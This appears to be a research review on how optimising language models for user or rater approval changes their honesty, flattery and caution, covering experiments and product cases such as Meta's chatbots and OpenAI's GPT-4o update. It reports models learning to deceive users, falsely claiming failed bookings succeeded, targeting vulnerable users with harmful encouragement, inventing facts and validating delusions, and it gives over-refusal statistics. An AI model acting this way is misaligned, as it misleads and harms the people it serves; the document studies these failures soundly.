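*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper from later that year, attributes an earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. That assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. To replace it, the researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. For reinforcement learning, they kept the human judgements of helpfulness but had an AI judge harmlessness against a short list of written principles.

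Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than the old one at the same level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections instead of dodging the question. However, Anthropic had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so part of the improvement in ratings may come from that new instruction.

### Training on users' reactions

Unlike a crowdworker looking for harm, a user who wants support for a plan gains something from a flattering answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such users' reactions become the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play the users.

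The simulated users gave something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each answer. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to compare. They then collected reactions to the updated model and trained it again, so small shifts could build up over several rounds.

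| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful action | A good experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
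| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Apart from some of the advice cases, the original model behaved almost entirely well, but harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so they immediately approved of a false confirmation that they would have rated quite differently at the airport. The trained model also learned to ask whether a trip to New York was wise given the weather. Training rewarded this cautious-sounding question because it distracted users from the failed booking. Optimising for approval can therefore produce cautious advice that is as dishonest as flattery.

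Few real users would reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. It could distinguish them by their background information, even when that information didn't mention gullibility. The theory would predict this, since a vulnerable user's messages are a different prompt from anyone else's.

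The two safeguards tested worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety comparisons into the training data barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the outright lies, but the model more often discouraged users from booking.

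Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Some trained models also reasoned in writing before answering, and this reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Winning over an audience

People can also reward a false claim just because it sounds better than the truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them without seeing the underlying facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most readers preferred. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the readers'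 comments.

The results below are for the variant with comments. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. GPT-4o judged which texts were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Product descriptions | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
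| Election messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Election messages | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

For one product, a sports watch case, the original model's description didn't mention the material. The trained model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product information. Leaving out the material was the cautious choice, but readers had no way to reward it.

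The effects are smaller than the paper's abstract makes them sound. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so approval and accuracy don't always conflict.

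El and Zou also tested one trained model on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, nearly the same rate as simulated readers. The simulation matched people's choices well in this case, though readers of product descriptions are easier to simulate than people in distress.

### Sounding right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on automatic rewards designed to resemble human judgement, then had real people evaluate the answers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

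For the passages, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes and another with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests to check each program. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program.

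| Training | Change in how often people judged answers correct | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 47% → 70% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 30% → 48% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct. The question-answering model defended its mistakes with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

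Critics who later examined the published code found that the passage experiment was less typical of RLHF than it had seemed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage. Under these conditions, a model can do little more than guess and argue well for its guess. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

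The critics then reran the Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training as it had in the original setup, so the missing text was not the only cause. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models. They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming experiment, where the code cut off about 30% of the task descriptions. The paper's first author replied that many training systems shorten long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it.

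The findings about human evaluators still hold, since evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the passage results are weak evidence about RLHF in general, because they apply to a model that can't find the answer and a judge that can't check it, which is close to the situation Lang and colleagues analysed. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this narrower reading. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

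Preference training may also make models less likely to flag their own mistakes. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that, when checking its own work, a model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and only about 45% afterwards. The preference pairs rewarded correct reasoning, not answers people liked. The trained models made fewer errors, so those that remained may have been harder to spot. Constantly rewarding "correct" answers may also have made the models more confident in general.

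### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, without preferences or rewards.

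On average, the warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in performance. Training for warmth made the models less likely to correct users, but they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

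The experiment doesn't show that preference training makes models warmer. If preference training does have that effect, for instance because raters like sympathetic answers, it could also make models less accurate, even when the raters never compared a true answer with a false one.

Warmth does not always have this drawback. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated counsellors in motivational interviewing, a method of helping people change a habit without arguing with them. Simply instructing Qwen3-8B to go along with a client's resistance made it more attuned to the client than the original in 81% of comparisons. It kept the conversation on the goal about as well as before (45%, where 50% means no change). Training with DPO produced a worse trade-off. When the rejected answers included confrontational ones, the trained model was more attuned in only 58% of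 comparisons, and its score for keeping to the goal was 42%. When the rejected answers were only those in which the counsellor gave in, neither quality changed much. The margins of error are about eight points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but penalising confrontation may also make a model worse at keeping the conversation on the goal.

### Simulated users and small models

Because Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, their results show that training can find and exploit a weakness in users' feedback, but not how many real users have it. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Simulated users also can't regret a decision a month later or stop using the product. The researchers judged that repeatedly training on real people's reactions would cost too much and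 might be unethical for topics like drug use. Companies with live products are better placed to run experiments on users, as Meta has done.

Most of these experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. A larger model may be able to answer correctly more often, but it may also be better at predicting what a user wants to hear. The few results on size don't suggest that the problem disappears in larger models. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in models with up to 27 billion parameters, the larger models in Blank and colleagues' study often gave in more readily, and training for warmth made even GPT-4o less accurate.

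The accuracy and safety rewards in commercial training should weaken the effect, but how much may depend on whether they cover the situations where it occurs. The safety data in Williams and colleagues' experiment consisted of general examples and did little to stop the model from encouraging the few users who rewarded encouragement.

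## Products trained or selected on users' reactions

Companies can train a model on their users' reactions and then see whether other users respond in the same way. They usually check with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. Chai Research and Meta have published results from products designed to be engaging. OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence about general assistants, where users' approval was one measure among several.

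### Chai: rewarding answers that get a reply

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to optimise such a chatbot directly for engagement. They took their training labels from ordinary use of the app, so nobody had to rate answers. In the simplest scheme, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent another message and as a failure if the conversation ended. Another scheme used the app's retry button, which replaces an answer with a new one. Replaced answers counted as failures and all others as successes.

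A small reward model was trained to predict these labels. The chatbot, which ran on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, stayed the same. It wrote four drafts of each answer, and the app showed the draft with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. In one short test, a reward model trained on 12 million answers to predict whether the user would reply made conversations 51% longer on average. The largest gain the researchers reported was 70%.

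They also tracked new users for 30 days. The table compares three reward models with the same chatbot running without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding answers that people didn't replace barely lengthened conversations but produced about twice the gain. Some of the extra messages may have come from people trying to repair a conversation that was going badly.

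The app's star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad answers matters more than giving outstanding ones. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the answers they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%.

Irvine and colleagues measured only how people used the app, so their results don't show whether the chosen drafts were more flattering or less careful. GPT-J was weak by later standards, so the reward model may often have been choosing a coherent draft over an incoherent one. But the retry label could discourage caution in a product that refuses requests. Someone who is refused has an obvious reason to ask for another answer, and that retry would mark the refusal as a failure even if it was right.

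### CharacterFlywheel: annotators who judge engagement

Meta pursued the same goal with larger models and paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, annotators chose the more engaging answer from each pair, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta then fine-tuned the chat model on high-scoring answers, trained it further with reinforcement learning and collected new conversations for the next round.

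After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran week-long A/B tests on eight new versions. It measured engagement by breadth, roughly the share of days on which the average user was active, and depth, the average amount of activity among people who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions improved both. The largest gains, from different versions, were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from new features rather than better conversation. For instance, letting the characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

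Version 12 was the exception. Its breadth hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model had scored its answers higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. On internal testers' prompts, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Meta concluded that it had optimised the model into regions where the reward model's scores were unreliable, the failure Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory. It has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

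Several forms of caution became rarer over the 15 versions. Refusals of harmless requests on user prompts fell from more than 20% of answers to under 5%. The share of answers with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

A taste for engaging answers doesn't explain all of this, because annotators also had to mark every refusal of a harmless request, and the developers used these marks to correct the model. The process didn't always reduce caution. Versions 5 and 6 refused more than 30% of harmless requests on internal prompts, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overcautious safety tuning. The main measures they list don't include how often the model agreed with users' mistakes, so it is unclear whether useful disagreement declined along with the lecturing.

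A style can also spread without any reward for it. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta considered training directly on users' reactions as well. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. They decided against using these models as rewards in reinforcement learning for several reasons:

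- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Training on these ratings would reward flattery.
- The share of positive reactions differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
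- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction to the latest answer.

The first of these could matter a good deal for advice. A careful adviser would ask about the rent and the person's savings before giving an opinion on the café, but training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might teach a model to skip those questions.

Meta used two of the predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help choose answers for the fine-tuning data. This still selects for what users like, though less strongly than using the predictions as a reward would.

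### Training on heart emojis

Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), had already tried training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from Meta AI, the company's general assistant, partly because it was associated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like the assistant may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

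Users give a heart to about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict whether a user would send one. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. When Meta tested ten versions of the assistant on users, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions. Meta could therefore use the scores to block a version likely to receive fewer hearts, although the researchers recommend doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

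The reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Arena voters penalise refusals too. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped. They left the bias in place and used a separate safety reward to counteract it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

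They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both learned from annotators' judgements. The heart reward was weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version and collected reactions to about a million prompts per version.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
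|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but a percentage of a reward score means little because only the difference between two scores matters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which Meta used to train the helpfulness model, the version without the heart reward would be preferred in about 52% of comparisons with the middle version and 56% with the last. The loss is therefore real, but smaller than "16%" suggests.

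The 28% gain in hearts is a rise from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers. The 9.7% gain in hearts is barely distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. That margin is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

The versions with a heart reward had safety violation rates 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher, as one would expect from a reward model that scores refusals low. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further. The versions with a heart reward also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so the small reduction in caution had some benefit. The researchers report no margins of error for these rates. They also didn't train a version without the safety reward, so the experiment can't show how much hearts alone would have changed the model.

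The clearest change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Rewarding hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. Both versions with a heart reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. The version with the largest weight on hearts overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. Chai's reward for continued conversation would have penalised these farewells, so training on different signals of engagement can have opposite effects.

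Some high-scoring answers were cautious. When a user said their day was going badly, the higher-scoring reply reassured them and listed places to get support. Another urged someone to leave "the thug life" and praised their potential in the same street slang. These are only examples, but they show that a reward for warmth can favour an answer that recommends the safer course if it sounds encouraging.

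### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change gave users' approval more influence by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

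A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen, as OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights. Suppose a warning about the café scores half a point higher than encouragement on the primary signal but one point lower on the thumbs signal. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the warning's total is 0.2 points higher. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, encouragement leads by 0.1, so training now pushes the model toward encouragement even though the scores on each signal are the same.

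OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and completed the release on 25 April.

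By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The company acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged "impulsive actions".

OpenAI comes closer than the other developers here to saying that training on approval changed what its model told people to do. Its account is still weak evidence about the size of the change, because it gives no count of impulsive recommendations before and after the update. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions.

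In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked favourable. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and, for some updates, to invite volunteers to try the model first.

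Later reporting suggests that OpenAI had been tracking more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by *New York Times* reporters with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users, and four employees said that users preferred the one it released, known internally as HH, and were most likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate the user.

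OpenAI's most vocal users complained about HH as soon as it came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". The A/B test may still have been right about the average user, because people who post about a chatbot's flattery may be unusually alert to it, while others give the same answer a thumbs-up and say nothing.

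The reporting also suggests that the problem began before OpenAI introduced the new reward signal in April. OpenAI's leaders started receiving strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The April thumbs signal may have made the model worse, but it can't explain the behaviour of a model released a month earlier.

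OpenAI then faced commercial pressure because it had made the model less agreeable. In August, it released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more, and some users complained that it was cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

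### Thumbs ratings and disempowerment

The GPT-4o account doesn't reveal which conversations users rated highly. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto examined this question using ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might leave people less in control of their own beliefs and choices. (Sharma also led the 2023 study of the Claude 2 reward model.) They defined three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

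- **Reality distortion** is the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, for example because the model declares a weak business plan flawless.
- **Value judgement distortion** is the risk that a user adopts the model's moral verdict in place of their own, for example on whether a partner who opposes the café is selfish.
- **Action distortion** is the risk that a user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a resignation letter the model wrote without considering whether they want to resign.

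The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. When reality distortion occurred, the model usually validated what the user already believed and rarely invented facts.

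Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subjects, so the difference isn't only due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Ratings differed when the transcript showed that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when a user had acted on the model's words or accepted its moral judgement and then expressed regret, for instance by saying "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the share remained above average when users had adopted a false belief; people can't mark an answer down for misleading them if they still believe it.

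The low ratings after regret partly result from how the classifier identified users who had acted against their values. It relied on expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to be dissatisfied. But someone who sends a message drafted by Claude may not regret it until the next morning, and a thumbs-up from the evening before would remain in the data.

The study also can't show that users preferred these answers to more careful ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody saw an alternative, and people who choose to leave ratings may differ from those who don't. For a fair comparison, researchers would show similar users two versions of the advice and ask for a second rating some weeks later.

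The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user asks for validation or for a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the answer it scored highest from increasingly large samples of these.

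Stronger selection by the standard reward model didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The share could have moved in either direction, as the researchers showed by also testing one artificial judge that always picked a disempowering answer when one was available and another that always avoided them. In the terms of Shapira and colleagues' theory, the reward model's preference for this behaviour was close to neutral on these prompts. Users appeared to favour disempowering answers and the reward model didn't, but optimising for its scores wouldn't have solved the problem.

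The average might hide a preference for disempowering answers on some prompts and against them on others. The model that graded the answers also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. And the test measures caution mainly as abstaining, rather than as giving safe advice. If a user asked Claude to make a value judgement for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while declining or turning the question back to the user's own values did not. A firm "Keep the job" could therefore count as disempowering, although it recommends the lower-risk option.

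### Annotators' preferences and users' reactions

Meta's heart experiment gives the clearest evidence about users' reactions, because Meta changed the weight on hearts while keeping the annotators' rewards the same. The hearts probably caused the added cheerfulness and the goodbyes. By contrast, the decline in refusals in CharacterFlywheel mainly reflects what Meta asked its annotators to reward and correct. Different guidelines might have preserved more caution, even in a product built for entertainment.

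Annotators and users don't necessarily disagree, however. In a small study for CharacterFlywheel, Meta found that the reward model trained on annotators' choices closely matched the models that predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up. This isn't surprising, since the annotators were trying to pick answers users would find engaging. In the heart experiment, the annotators' helpfulness reward also tended to agree with the heart reward, while the safety reward tended to conflict with it. What annotators are asked to judge may therefore matter more than whether they are paid.

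OpenAI's account is less useful for separating the effects of users' reactions from those of annotators' judgements, because the company doesn't say how much of its primary reward signal came from annotators. The Claude results can't separate them either. Users gave higher ratings to whole conversations with disempowerment potential, while the standard reward model was neutral, but users rated real conversations and the reward model scored invented ones. A direct comparison would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, using annotators' judgements for one copy and users' reactions for the other.

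Even when training relies on annotators, A/B tests let users' reactions influence which model is released. If a company tests five versions and releases the one that people return to most, it is applying best-of-N selection to whole models. Five is a small N, but this selection can favour any difference between the versions, including habits that no reward model was trained to detect. Repeating it with every release could let a small bias accumulate.

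### What developers say they optimise for

Developers now describe their goals differently. Nie and colleagues present engagement as the objective for Meta's characters, with safety and faithfulness to each character's instructions as additional requirements. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

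Chai's experiment somewhat supports this distinction, since the rewards that increased retention most were not those that produced the longest conversations. A person who gets a quick, sound answer about a commercial lease may well return with another question, but people can also return for praise. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but it does show that frequent use is a poor measure of whether a product is helping someone.

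In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out how its model Claude should behave. The company writes that Claude should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that a standard reward model may not be enough to achieve this. Its recommendations include reward models that explicitly value users' control over their own decisions, and training on how people fare over time instead of on their immediate satisfaction.

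Both companies say short-term approval is not a sufficient goal, though OpenAI still treats return visits as evidence of success. In their statements, neither company discloses how much weight it gives each reward signal or how much engagement it would give up for better advice, so outsiders have to judge the result from how the released models behave.

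## Measurements of released models: refusing, warning, guessing and agreeing

Developers and outside researchers have tested released models for several forms of caution, and the results for one form don't reliably predict the results for others. For example, Anthropic's recent models have become less likely to flatter users, but one of the newest still guesses on half of the factual questions it can't answer correctly.

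### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that sound harmful. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested 32 models on 80,000. It searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to judge answers to two smaller sets, one of hard prompts and one of truly harmful prompts. On samples from two models, the results of the phrase search and GPT-4 differed by 1% to 2%. The harmful prompts matter because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

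Anthropic publishes both kinds of result for its own models. In November 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the rates from the September 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic updates them regularly, so small differences from the 2025 figures mean little.

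| Model | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests answered unsafely: API | Harmful requests answered unsafely: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

The API columns show the model on its own, as software developers get it. On claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt containing Anthropic's standing instructions. With this prompt, Fable 5.1 gave about a tenth as many unsafe answers but began to refuse roughly one harmless request in 300. The model is the same in both cases, so the extra caution came from the system prompt and not from training.

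These rates are very low, but they include only answers that decline to engage, so a useful answer with excessive caveats is not counted. The rates also come from a company testing its own models.

In coding, it is harder for models to refuse malicious requests while still helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones about computer security. Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of the legitimate requests but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of the legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused just as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 99% of the legitimate ones, so a model can refuse more malicious requests without refusing many more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer Opus 5.5 assisted with legitimate security tasks more often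 than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

Some of the caution users encounter comes from software separate from the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass requests on certain topics to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. The refusal rates in the table do not include these safeguards. A user whose harmless question triggers one might reasonably think Fable 5 is overcautious, even though Fable 5 never answered the question.

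### Partial answers

Early assistants often gave evasive replies to anything sensitive. Anthropic's current test for harmful requests measures whether the answer helped with the harm, so a model can pass without refusing, by redirecting the user or doing the legitimate part of the task.

Anthropic's reviewers describe several such answers from the model behind Fable 5.1. A user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model engaged with the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. In another test, it helped with the messages for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and made-up account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

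Partial answers can also reveal too much. When one user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities, the model kept declining but described how to make one. When another user asked about injecting a drug, it declined to name a dose, then gave detailed advice on making the injection safer. Anthropic's test marked many answers of this kind as unsafe, even when they discouraged drug use, because it grades procedural detail strictly. That accounts for part of Fable 5.1's 5.3%. In July, Anthropic had noted that Opus 5's answers about reducing harm were also often longer and more detailed than they should have been.

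A partial answer may avoid much of the penalty that Arena voters impose on refusals, since it gives the user some help. Developers could prefer partial answers for that reason, or because they are safer, since a person who is going to inject a drug anyway may be better off with advice than with a refusal. The test results can't show which motive mattered more.

### Medical disclaimers

Warnings have declined more visibly than refusals. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. (Sonali Sharma is not the Sharma who led the studies of Claude.) The team took 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and submitted each one three times to models released between 2022 and early 2025.

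The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but almost none about medication. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added them to 57.2% of its answers. Each model counts equally in the yearly averages, so the other eight models from that year must have averaged a little over 1%.

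Comparing models from the same developer is fairer, and it also shows a decline.

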